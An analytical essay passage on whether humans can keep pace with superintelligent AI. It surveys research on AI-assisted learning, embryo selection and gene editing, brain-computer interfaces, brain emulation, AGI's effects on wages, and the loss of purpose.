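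Bean's participants were members of the public who struggled mostly with communication, and better design could reduce that difficulty. The hotel reviews show a more lasting problem, because AI will become harder for people to correct as it improves, just as chess programs did. Correcting it also takes a skill that people may lose after years of delegating the work.

### When AI helps people learn

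These learners' results depended more on whether they still did the part of the task they were supposed to be learning than on which model they used. Bastani and colleagues used GPT-4 for both of their programs, so the choice of model doesn't explain why some learners gained and others lost. The Harvard tutor made students try first, and the communication coach left the talking to learners, but the plain program in Turkey gave answers to anyone who asked. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of AI mentoring for disadvantaged pupils, similarly suggests that the rules around an AI may matter more than the model.

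Seeing the solution isn't always harmful, though. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a mathematics experiment with 274 people. Those who got help from ChatGPT that included worked solutions had learning gains of 17 percent, compared with about 2 percent for those without help. A worked solution teaches very little unless people read it to learn how to solve the next problem, rather than just to finish the current one.

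Withholding the answer doesn't guarantee progress either, as the tutor version in Turkey showed. Those pupils were reviewing topics a teacher had just covered, while the Harvard students were learning new material, and an explanation probably helps more the first time. Staff in Turkey also stayed in the room to stop pupils from opening other websites. At home, pupils can switch from a tutor that makes them work for the answer to a chatbot that simply gives it.

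None of these studies measured general intelligence. They tested whether people could solve problems in a particular topic, use one software library, find growths or quote an essay, so they don't support the claim that AI makes people more or less intelligent in general. Someone who learned less about Trio may have lost nothing else. Earlier research on training also suggests that learning more about fluid flow may not improve a person's other skills.

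The trials don't involve a superintelligence either. Most used GPT-4 or similar models, which today's best systems far surpass. But it isn't obvious that a cleverer model would teach better. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference in effect between ChatGPT-3.5 and the more capable ChatGPT-4, perhaps because university exercises rarely needed anything the older model couldn't do. A superintelligence might still find much better explanations, or work out exactly which question would make a particular pupil think.

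A machine that was always right would also make delegation more tempting. A pupil in Turkey who copied an AI's answer had about a 50% chance of copying a wrong one, which gave her some reason to check it. If every answer were right, she could get full marks on all her work before the exam by copying.

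## Whether the brain could be improved far enough and soon enough

Even a pupil who never copied an answer could learn only as much as her brain allowed. People have proposed raising that limit by choosing or editing the genes that build the brain, connecting it to a computer, or replacing it with software. Any of these would matter beside a superintelligence only if it raised the limit a long way while people still had time to use the improvement.

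### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and place one of the resulting embryos in the womb. Before choosing which one, they can take a few cells from each embryo and read its DNA. A polygenic score predicts a trait from DNA by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants, so parents who want a clever child can choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence. They are choosing among children they might have had anyway, because selection doesn't alter any embryo's DNA.

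Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much parents could gain this way. Their estimate comes down to a short formula:

gain = *i* × *r* × 7.5 IQ points

Here *i* is the expected lead of the best of *n* embryos over the average one, in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between the score and the genetic differences between siblings. Those differences have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points if genes explain half the variation in IQ and half of the genetic variation lies within families, since √(15² × ½ × ½) = 7.5. For ten embryos *i* is 1.54, so a perfect score (*r* = 1) would add about 11.5 points.

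Real scores are far from perfect. Researchers usually build them by comparing unrelated people, which mixes up the effects of genes and upbringing. If clever parents pass on their genes and also fill the house with books, a variant may seem to raise intelligence when it is merely common in bookish families. Such a variant doesn't help in choosing between embryos who would all grow up in the same house. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that companies therefore need to test their scores on siblings.

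The difference can be large. In *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, a score built from published data explained 12 percent of the variation in general ability at age 25, which is a correlation of about 0.35. But that figure doesn't come from comparing siblings. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* used 4,968 British children and their parents to separate the two influences, and the effect of a similar score fell by 0.15 once the parents' own genes were taken into account. Subtracting one from the other is crude, because the scores and the ages differ, but it leaves about 0.20. Siblings' scores vary only 1/√2 as much as the whole population's, so

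*r* ≈ 0.20 × (15/√2) / 7.5 ≈ 0.28.

Herasight, an American company that sells embryo selection, reports something much better. Its researchers compared more than 5,000 pairs of siblings and estimated an effect of 0.448, which makes *r* about 0.63. The gains for an average couple would then be:

| Embryos | Perfect score | Herasight's score (*r* = 0.63) | Rough estimate from published scores (*r* = 0.28) |
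|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 11.8 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.3 | 6.8 |

The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that any score of this type could add at most about 6 points with ten embryos, less than Herasight claims to offer already. Most of this disagreement is about measurement. Most of the siblings Herasight studied had taken a 13-question test that lasts a few minutes and gives rather different results when people repeat it. The raw effect on that test was 0.355, which works out at 5.8 points. The researchers then adjusted for the test's unreliability, because random errors make a real connection look weaker. That seems fair, since parents presumably care about their child's intelligence rather than the score on this test. But Herasight has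 kept its method secret, so outsiders can't rebuild the score to check it.

The Infinitesimal discusses a large British analysis in which the effects of genetic variants on the people who inherited them had a correlation of −0.59 with the effects associated with their parents' variants. Taken literally, this would mean that variants that make a child more intelligent also tend to make parents worse at fostering their child's intelligence. The Infinitesimal instead suggests that an unidentified factor is distorting the scores.

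Even a reliable score would lose much of its value in the clinic. IVF patients typically have about five embryos, according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. The analysis estimated that choosing among ten embryos with the scores of 2016 would gain about 3 IQ points in theory, but only 0.39 and 0.68 points after adjusting for the outcomes of two real groups of patients. If Herasight's 7 points shrank in the same proportion, 1 or 2 would remain.

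A gain of a few IQ points matters more to a society than to a family. If everyone gained 7 points, about four times as many people would score above 145, and some of them would probably make discoveries that nobody else would have made. But for one child, the gain is slightly less than the 8 points by which a person's score typically changes on a retest a month later. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

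### Many generations in a dish

Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain, and no woman could safely provide that many eggs. Scientists might be able to make eggs instead. In 2025, Shoukhrat Mitalipov and colleagues at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and got them to discard half of their chromosomes, as a normal egg does. They fertilised 82 of these eggs. About 9 percent developed for six days, and all of those had abnormal chromosomes.

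If scientists could reliably turn stem cells into eggs and sperm, they could select embryos over several generations without waiting for anyone to grow up. They could choose the best embryo, turn its cells into eggs or sperm, combine these with sperm or eggs made from another chosen embryo, and repeat. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* says that this could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations, and that making the eggs and sperm is the main technical obstacle. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that ten rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos could add up to 130 IQ points. An IQ of 230 has no clear meaning, but the resulting child might well be cleverer than anyone who has ever lived.

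Selection has moved a trait that far in chickens. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same feed, and after eight weeks the modern birds weighed more than four times as much. But birds bred to grow this fast often have leg and heart problems. Nobody knows what the equivalent problems would be in a brain, and scientists would find out only after the children were born.

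### Editing genes

Editing an embryo could give a child genetic variants that neither parent has. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. Companies have since taken up embryo editing, including Preventive, which wants to use it to prevent inherited disease. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Sam Altman was among Preventive's backers.

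Inherited diseases are an easier target for gene editing because one faulty gene can cause them, whereas intelligence depends on thousands of variants that each have a very small effect. If a typical edit added 0.2 IQ points, an embryo would need 50 successful edits to gain 10 points, and each edit would risk damaging DNA elsewhere. Scientists would also have to know which variants cause differences in intelligence. A polygenic score can make predictions using variants that are merely near the causal ones on the chromosome, but editing those nearby variants would not raise intelligence.

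Writing a whole genome from scratch would remove the limit on the number of genetic changes. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* roughly estimated in 2016 that this would cost up to a billion dollars and take more than 15 years to develop. The resulting baby would still need years to grow up, and none of these genetic methods helps people who are already alive.

### Brain-computer interfaces

Adults could use a brain-computer interface. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, put its first implant into a human brain in January 2024. The patient, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed below the shoulders, and the implant's 1,024 electrodes let him move a cursor by thinking about moving it. Neuralink reported that he reached 8 bits per second on a test of clicking squares in a grid. Its engineers scored about 10 with a mouse. By January 2026 the company had 21 people in its trials.

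University researchers have gone further by decoding attempted speech. Francis Willett and colleagues (2023) at Stanford recorded brain activity from a woman with ALS who could no longer speak clearly, and converted her attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. Nicholas Card and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Davis, got 97.5 percent of words right for a man with the same disease, at about half that speed. Willett's 62 words a minute is about 5 bits per second, by the same method that puts an expert typist at 10.

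These results are very valuable for people who can't move or speak, but a healthy person would gain nothing from them, because a mouse or a voice already works at least as well. Better electrodes may not change this. If conscious thought runs at about 10 bits per second, even an implant that reads it perfectly will be no faster.

Sending information into the brain isn't obviously more promising. *SRG 4*, a guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises his reasons for doubting that implants would produce superintelligence. Surgery is risky, the eyes already deliver information very well, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks after the information arrives. An implant also couldn't simply download a skill, because each brain stores concepts differently.

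No published trial has shown that a brain implant makes a healthy person more intelligent. Surgeons put brain implants only into people who are ill, so the nearest evidence comes from patients. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) used electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to record the firing patterns that occurred when the patients remembered pictures correctly. Playing these patterns back through the electrodes improved the patients' memory by about 35 percent, but only on tests like the one used for the recordings, which is far from a general improvement.

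Researchers can test weak electrical stimulation through the scalp on healthy people, but the results conflict. Shrey Grover and colleagues (2022) stimulated people over 65 for 20 minutes on each of four days and found that the participants remembered more words from a list a month later. But when Jared Horvath, Jason Forte and Olivia Carter (2015) pooled studies of single sessions with a steady current, they found no reliable effect on thinking.

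Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, hopes to avoid implants in brain tissue. It launched in January 2026 with about $250 million from OpenAI and others, and plans to use ultrasound and specially designed molecules to communicate with far more neurons than electrodes can reach. It had no results in people at the time. If the technique works, it would remove much of the surgical risk, but that was only the first of Bostrom's objections.

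### Copying a brain into software

Whole brain emulation would replace the biological brain entirely. Chalmers describes several ways to do it. Scientists might freeze a brain, cut it into very thin slices, record every neuron and connection, and run the result as a program. Tiny machines might instead replace the neurons one at a time, each first learning to imitate its neuron. A good enough scanner might copy a brain without harming it, but Chalmers saw no prospect of one soon.

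The slicing method works on a small scale. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a simple simulation from the map. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the simulated brain activated the neurons a real fly uses to extend its mouthparts. In 2025 another consortium, MICrONS, published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, which took up 1.6 petabytes. A human brain is about 1.3 million times as large, so mapping one in the same detail would take

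1.6 × 1.3 million ≈ 2 million petabytes.

Storing a map of a brain may be easier than using it to simulate the brain. A map of dead tissue doesn't record how strongly each connection worked or how it would have changed with experience. Biologists finished mapping the 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986, and they still have no simulation that does everything the worm does.

In a later reply to critics, Chalmers doubted that emulation would come within decades. He guessed that scientists would probably be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100, then allowed another century for any remaining structure and one more for the body and its surroundings. AI might speed up this work enormously, but then machines would be ahead of humans before the first person was copied.

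### Joining with the machines

Not everyone who wants people to merge with machines would worry if this happened only after superintelligence arrived. Chalmers, for example, prefers integration at either time to the three other outcomes he considers. Extinction is obviously bad, isolation would cut people off from progress elsewhere, and life as the machines' inferiors might lose much of its significance, even if the machines cared about human happiness above everything else.

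In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that tiny robots will link the human cortex to computers during the 2030s, and that people will have multiplied their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. Musk argues that people must merge with AI or become obsolete, though Erler and Müller point out that he is much less clear about how they would do so. In a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, Altman wrote that merging was probably the best outcome available. He thought it had already begun, since phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He wrote that it might involve electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. Such a friendship would be easy to achieve, but it would not make the person more intelligent.

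A closer connection runs into the slowness of the brain. Suppose that a person and a machine work as one mind, the brain does a share *b* of the work, and the machine does the rest *k* times faster than a brain would. The two together are faster than the brain alone by a factor of

1 / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/*k*).

With *b* = 0.1 and *k* = 10,000, the merged mind would be just under 10 times faster than a brain alone. A machine working alone would be 10,000 times faster than the brain, and so about a thousand times faster than the merged mind. Making the machine faster would hardly help, so the only remedy is to give the brain less to do. Chalmers accepts that to match the machines in the long run, people would probably have to give up their biological core entirely.

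Some philosophers hold that only living tissue can be conscious. If they are right, people who replaced their brains would end their own experience, which raises the question of whether anyone would have been enhanced. Chalmers thinks a system's organisation matters more to consciousness than its material. He argues that someone whose neurons were replaced one by one with perfect substitutes would most likely stay conscious throughout, because it is hard to believe that her experience would vanish at a particular neuron, or fade while she sincerely reported that nothing had changed.

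An upload could be conscious without being the person who was copied. If a scanner copied someone without harming her, she would still be there afterwards, and few people would say that she was also in the computer. Destroying the original doesn't seem to make the copy her. Gradual replacement avoids having two candidates at once, and Chalmers considers it the safest way to upload, but the philosopher Susan Schneider warns in *Artificial You* (2019) that even people who replace their brains piece by piece might not survive. No experiment could settle this, because the finished replacement would say that it felt fine and remembered everything whether or not the original person was still there.

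People who uploaded their minds to keep up with machines would also have to keep changing how they think. A copy that ran quickly but thought exactly like its original would soon fall behind machines with better designs. After enough redesigns, the copy might have little in common with the person who uploaded.

### Enhancing people before building superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares have a more modest aim for enhancement, which is to make people clever enough to build a safe superintelligence rather than to match one. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they compare today's AI researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they were close to making gold. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were fooling themselves and expect a plan to work only when it would. Such people would also have ordinary human feelings,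 which no one knows how to give a machine.

The comparison with alchemists suggests an objection, because Isaac Newton, one of the cleverest people in history, was an alchemist. He wrote about a million words on alchemy, and his intelligence didn't stop him from fooling himself about chemistry. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that they mean people more intelligent than Newton, but no such person is known, and the claim that good judgment would come with the extra intelligence is a guess. Enhanced people might also use their talents to build dangerous machines sooner.

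Yudkowsky and Soares insist that governments shut down the leading AI companies first, because enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment and couldn't win a race against companies that skipped the problem. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they call the prospects for enhancement very uncertain and recommend that people try several other approaches too. They also acknowledge that a group of geniuses in charge of superintelligence might seize power. To reduce that risk, they suggest choosing people who are visibly altruistic, raising their intelligence slowly and giving them well-designed institutions.

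Dario Amodei expects the opposite order. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is cleverer than a Nobel prize winner in most fields, and predicts that they would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He reasons that most progress comes from a few discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His estimate allows for slow experiments, such as drug trials.

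If Amodei is right, the best tools for improving the brain will come from the same machines that people wanted to keep up with. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept some help from AI built only for biotechnology, but the systems Amodei describes are very close to the ones they want to ban. Both sides could be right about the biology, but they disagree about whether anyone would be alive to use those tools.

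### Twenty years to grow up

A child takes about twenty years to become an adult, and no discovery about embryos will shorten that. An embryo that parents choose this month will be a baby in 2027, an adult in 2047 and perhaps a trained researcher in the early 2050s.

AI forecasts vary a great deal, but few leave that much time. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus put the arrival of the first general AI system at October 2032, when the child would be five. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when she would be about one. The latest of these dates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its median expert, assuming that general AI comes before 2100, expects it in 2050, when she would be 22 or 23. The institute has also said that experts like these tend to underestimate AI.

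Even if AI speeds up biology as much as Amodei describes, improving embryos would take too long. If the AI he describes appeared in 2028 and perfected embryo selection or editing 5 to 10 years later, the first children to benefit would reach adulthood between about 2053 and 2058. A treatment for adult brains would avoid that wait and is the only biological route that could plausibly work soon enough to keep up with the machines, but nobody has a good candidate for one.

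Because of this delay, the ban Yudkowsky and Soares want would have to keep AI companies everywhere shut for about 25 years, and with the methods available now, the result would be people only a few IQ points smarter than they would otherwise have been. Producing people smarter than von Neumann would probably take iterated selection, which doesn't exist yet, so the ban might have to last 40 years or more. If OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence rose only as fast as human brains improved, at 7 IQ points a generation, they would also barely change in a lifetime.

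Enhancement would reach some people long before others. The Guardian reported in 2024 that Heliospect Genomics was offering to test 100 embryos for up to $50,000, on top of the cost of IVF, and promising gains of more than six IQ points. Martschenko and Trejo (2026) compare the market to the film *Gattaca*, in which society splits into genetic haves and have-nots. Ancestry is also a barrier, because genetic scores work best for people whose ancestry resembles that of the people in the data. Herasight's score kept only 66 percent of its predictive strength among African Americans and 59 percent among East Asian Americans, although the second figure comes from 136 people.

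Gains of a few IQ points would add a little to the advantages the rich already have. Iterated selection could produce a much wider gap. That gap would matter most under the plan to enhance people before building superintelligence, because a small group of unusual people would then decide what kind of superintelligence everyone else had to live with.

People might also lose the freedom to refuse enhancement. Erler and Müller worry most about soldiers, who have to obey orders and whose commanders are interested in implants that would speed up decisions. They also describe headbands that some Chinese schools have tried on pupils to measure their attention, although researchers doubt that the devices are reliable. If only enhanced people could keep up with machines, employers could make implants hard to refuse by not hiring people without them.

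## Whether people who are outclassed lose their work and their purpose

An employer may still hire a less capable worker when better ones are available, because the better ones can't do everything at once. People without implants might therefore find work alongside enhanced colleagues, and even alongside machines that are better than them at every task. They are less certain to earn enough to live on, and even people who earn a living may not feel that anyone needs them.

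### Trading with a machine that is better at everything

Suppose a machine can answer 20 letters or draw 100 designs in an hour, and a person can answer one letter or draw one design in the same time. The machine is better at both, but its lead is smaller with letters. Each letter takes the machine three minutes, in which it could have drawn five designs, while the person gives up only one design to answer a letter. If the machine's owner gives the person three designs for each letter answered, the owner gains two designs, and the person gets three designs for an hour's work instead of one.

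Economists say that the person has a comparative advantage in letters. David Ricardo used the idea in 1817 to explain why Portugal might buy cloth from England even if Portugal could make it with less labour. Someone who is worse at everything nearly always has a comparative advantage in something, because they are unlikely to be worse by exactly the same factor at every task. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith applies this to machines, arguing that as long as machine time is scarce, its owners will want to use it for the most valuable tasks and pay people to do the rest. Smith has since clarified that he considers this possible but not guaranteed.

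Ricardo's argument shows that some price will benefit both sides, but the price may be very low. If an hour of machine time costs a dollar and replaces 20 hours of a person's letter-writing, no one need pay a person more than

$1 / 20 = 5 cents

an hour for it. Anyone who asked for ten cents would lose the job to another rented machine. Smith's high-paying jobs therefore need machine time to stay expensive. At $1,000 an hour, the ceiling on the person's wage would be a comfortable $50.

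Even five cents an hour might not mean poverty, because machines would make other things cheaper too. If a hundred designs cost a dollar, an hour's pay for answering letters would buy five, while the same person working without machines could have made only one in that hour. But machines can't make more land, and if rent stayed where it is now, nobody could house a family on five cents an hour.

Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can, could push wages below what people need to live on. Companies might add artificial workers much faster than they could add land, buildings and equipment. Each extra worker, human or artificial, would then have less to work with and add less to output, so wages would fall.

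### What happened to the horses

The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief thought people might lose their place in the economy as horses had. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, a 2015 article by Brynjolfsson and McAfee, reports that the American population of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even though railways had taken over long journeys and the telegraph had replaced the Pony Express. Trains also created work for horses, which hauled the extra goods to and from the stations. Then cars and tractors arrived, and by 1960 only about three million horses were left.

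Farmers stopped keeping horses whose work was worth less than the cost of their feed, stabling and care. Those horses presumably still had a comparative advantage over tractors in something, but that wasn't enough to make them worth keeping. In 1900, an optimist could have pointed out that horses had survived every new machine so far, and people now say the same about workers.

High productivity does not protect workers from being replaced. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, gives the example of telephone operators. Thirty years earlier, several thousand of them had handled a million long-distance calls, and by 1979 a few dozen could do it. Calls per operator kept rising and would become infinite when the last operator left. Leontief also doubted that workers could save their jobs by accepting less pay, because a large wage cut would delay the adoption of machines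 but the machines would keep improving.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee reply that people, unlike horses, can own property, vote and revolt. They think Leontief missed important differences of this kind, but he had written in 1979 that "human beings are not horses; they can reason", and that they can also vote. He wanted governments to shorten the working week and top up people's incomes. The average week in American manufacturing had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s and then stayed there, and he didn't expect the market to shorten it again.

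The point about property is true of people in general but not of most people who would need it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee themselves cite estimates that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5 percent of its wealth, and that the richest 1 percent of the world owned 48 percent in 2014. Voters could spread ownership more widely. Alaskans voted two to one for a fund that invests part of the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend, which came to $1,884 each in 2014. That is not enough to live on, so an equivalent fund for AI would have to be much larger. It would also depend on votes still counting once governments no longer needed their citizens' work, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

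Brynjolfsson and McAfee put more faith in wants that only other people can satisfy. Fans want to see human athletes, and regulars go to a bar partly to see the bartender. Horses kept some work of this kind, in racing and riding schools, but far too little to employ 21 million of them.

### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if AGI made it possible to do every kind of work with enough computing power, including physical work through robots. Restrepo also assumes that computing power is limited at any moment but keeps growing without end.

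He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, which doesn't. If people alone did some of the bottleneck work, that work would hold back the rest of the economy, so machines eventually take part in all of it. People may keep some supplementary work, because the computing power needed to automate it is worth more elsewhere.

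Machines and people can then substitute for each other. Someone who does a job saves the economy the computing power that the job would otherwise have used, and a competitive market pays exactly what that saving is worth:

wage = *A* × *c*

Here *c* is the computing power needed to replace the person at the most demanding work they can do, and *A* is what one more unit of computing power would add to output. This generalizes the five-cent calculation. People who do supplementary work that machines don't do earn less than one would expect from their *c*, since otherwise automating that work would be profitable.

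A surgeon today earns a lot partly because few people can operate. Once machines can, that premium disappears, and she earns only what it would cost to run the machine in her place. Her wage also stops rising with the economy. If *C* is the computing power needed to replace everybody and *Q* is the computing power that exists, labour's share of income can't exceed

*C* / (*Q* + *C*).

*C* stays about the same while *Q* keeps growing, so the share falls towards zero and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computers.

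Restrepo's figures allow a rough guess at how long this might take. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. If replacing a person took as much computing power as the lower estimate for a brain, replacing eight billion people would take 8 × 10²⁵ operations per second. Computing power would have to grow 80,000-fold before its owners received half of all income, which would take a little over 16 years if it doubled every year. With the higher estimate, it would take about 23 years. These guesses could easily be too long, because a machine may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job, as a calculator does for arithmetic.

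Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If a small group of them moved to a zone without AGI and kept producing things the old way, they would earn as much as they used to. If they could earn less than that outside, moving them into the zone would raise the economy's output, but a competitive market already arranges work so that no such move could raise it. The argument applies only to workers' total earnings, so individuals could still lose heavily. If progress comes from sudden advances in what AI can do, rather than from a gradual increase in computing power, Restrepo expects a group's wages to drop abruptly when machines become able to do the last task that only those workers could do.

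The argument also assumes that people and computing power are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AGI would need farmland, and the machine economy might outbid it for the land. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if other inputs such as land are scarce, but he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. His disagreement with Barnett is therefore largely about how much AGI could expand that supply.

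Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident that workers would gain. In *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, they note that he compares full automation with none at all. The economy is already partly automated, and going from there to full automation might leave workers worse off. In the past, wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of people's jobs. The owners of AI might also become powerful enough to stop markets from paying workers what they contribute.

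They also doubt that computing power could replace athletes, since people watch sport for the human struggle. But they think growth could become independent of human work even if machines never learned to do all of it. They also point out that automation can be possible long before it is worth paying for, citing a study of jobs that computer vision could already do. The study estimated that people would remain cheaper at some of these jobs for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

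### Jobs in 2026

Unemployment has not reached the scale that Leontief feared. The best evidence of an effect so far concerns young people. Brynjolfsson, now at Stanford, and his colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen study records from the payroll company ADP, which cover millions of American workers. In August 2025 they reported that since late 2022, employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, put the gap at 19 percent.

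Older workers in the same jobs did much better in the 2025 data. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggested that AI can replace graduates' book knowledge more easily than older workers' experience. If so, companies may be saving money on beginners and will run short of experienced people later.

There are other possible explanations besides AI. American interest rates began to rise in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a tax change that year made programmers more expensive to employ. Advertisements for programming jobs started to fall months before ChatGPT came out. The Stanford researchers tried to rule out such causes by comparing workers inside the same company, which removes anything that affects the whole company equally. The gap also remained when they left out technology firms. But a company that needs to save money for any reason may stop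 hiring beginners first, and more so in some departments than in others.

We also can't use the gap to work out how many jobs AI has destroyed. If 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten switch from the exposed jobs to the others, the groups become 90 and 110. Employment in the exposed jobs is then 18 percent lower than in the others, although everyone is still working.

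Other researchers have found very little effect on work. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations with official pay records and found that chatbots had not changed average earnings or hours by more than a percent or two. Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in America was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet were new. Both results are reassuring about chatbots, but the data mostly come from before companies began using AI that carries out long tasks on its own. Averages over whole occupations could also hide the trouble beginners are having.

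### Not being missed

Even if Restrepo is right about total wages, people might miss the feeling that somebody depends on them. He observes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, whereas hardly anyone would notice in the economy he describes.

We partly know what happens to people who have nothing to do. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed. The villagers had all day to read, yet they borrowed only about half as many books from the library as when the mill was running. The men walked more slowly down the main street and kept stopping. But the villagers were also very poor, and poverty alone might have made them listless.

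A German study comes closer to separating purpose from money. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) followed people who were unemployed until they reached retirement. Their days changed little when they became pensioners, but they became clearly more satisfied with their lives. The most likely reason is that nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. If so, some of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to do what others do, and that part might disappear in a society where hardly anyone worked. But a generation that grew up after AGI would have no working life to look back on, as most pensioners do.

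### Why being second might matter

People could also find themselves inferior to machines outside work. Chalmers fears that life as the machines' inferiors could lose much of its significance, and adds that it might be unworkable because the machines would run so much faster. But he says little about why significance should depend on being their equal.

The German philosopher Günther Anders described the feeling behind this worry in *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956). In 1942, in exile in California, he took a friend to an exhibition of new machines. During the demonstrations, the friend fell silent and hid his hands behind his back. Anders thought he was ashamed of how clumsy his hands were compared with the machines. He called this "Promethean shame", the shame of having been born instead of designed. Anders added that a light bulb has a kind of immortality that people lack, because an identical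 one can replace it. Software has even more of this immortality, because its owners can copy it a thousand times.

Anders diagnosed this shame but didn't recommend it. Somebody who feels it is judging himself by the machine's standard, and he needn't. Few people are ashamed that a crane can lift more than they can, but a machine that thinks better may bother them more, because people have long regarded thinking as what sets them apart.

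In a 2013 article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar considered a more practical danger, that enhancement could produce "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ordinary people. Most of us accept experiments on mice that might save human lives because we think people matter more than mice. By the same reasoning, post-persons might be justified in sacrificing people. Agar concluded it would be wrong to create such beings. His argument concerned enhanced humans, but it would also apply to machines if machines could have moral status at all.

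The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that there is no moral status higher than that of a person. On his view, anyone who can give reasons and respond to them counts fully as a person, and being better at it doesn't make anyone count for more. We already apply this principle to each other, since we don't think a surgeon may take a slow learner's organs to save a physicist. A superintelligence might not share this view, and in that case its power would matter more than its status.

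Lee Sedol is the best-known person to have quit something because a machine was better at it. He retired from professional Go in November 2019, at 36, three years after losing to AlphaGo. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told The New York Times that he could no longer enjoy the game.

One champion's experience is weak evidence about everyone else. Lee had spent his life trying to be the best, but he was also in a long dispute with the Korean Go association, and by 2019 younger players had overtaken him. Shin Jin-seo, who became the strongest of them, built his style on studying the programs and kept playing. Lee's complaint was still reasonable, because if someone's purpose is to find the best move anyone can find, a machine that always finds a better one takes that purpose away.

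### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess has thrived since machines surpassed human players. Chess.com, the largest online chess site, passed 100 million members in 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Many of those accounts must be dormant, and much of the boom came from the pandemic and a television series about a chess prodigy. But machines had been unbeatable for well over a decade by then, and that didn't put people off. Chess programs have their own championships, but far fewer people watch them than watch Magnus Carlsen, even though the programs play far better.

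Agar argues in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) that we take an interest in what people achieve partly because we can imagine ourselves doing it. A spectator can feel how hard it is for Carlsen to find a move, but she can't recognise any such difficulty in a chess program.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that most paid work is bad for people and that we should be glad to lose it. He considers two replacements. People could turn themselves into cyborgs to keep up with machines, or they could give up competing with machines and devote themselves to games, broadly understood. He prefers games. He takes his idea of them from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could get the ball into the hole most easily by carrying it there, but the point is to do it the hard way,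 so a machine that plays better has no effect on the golfer's reason to play.

Unlike golf, medical research has a purpose beyond the activity itself. A chemist who spends 20 years looking for a drug wants patients to recover, and if a machine finds the drug in an afternoon, her only remaining reason to keep looking is enjoyment. Chess was unusually easy for people to keep playing after computers surpassed them because nobody had ever needed the moves for anything outside the game.

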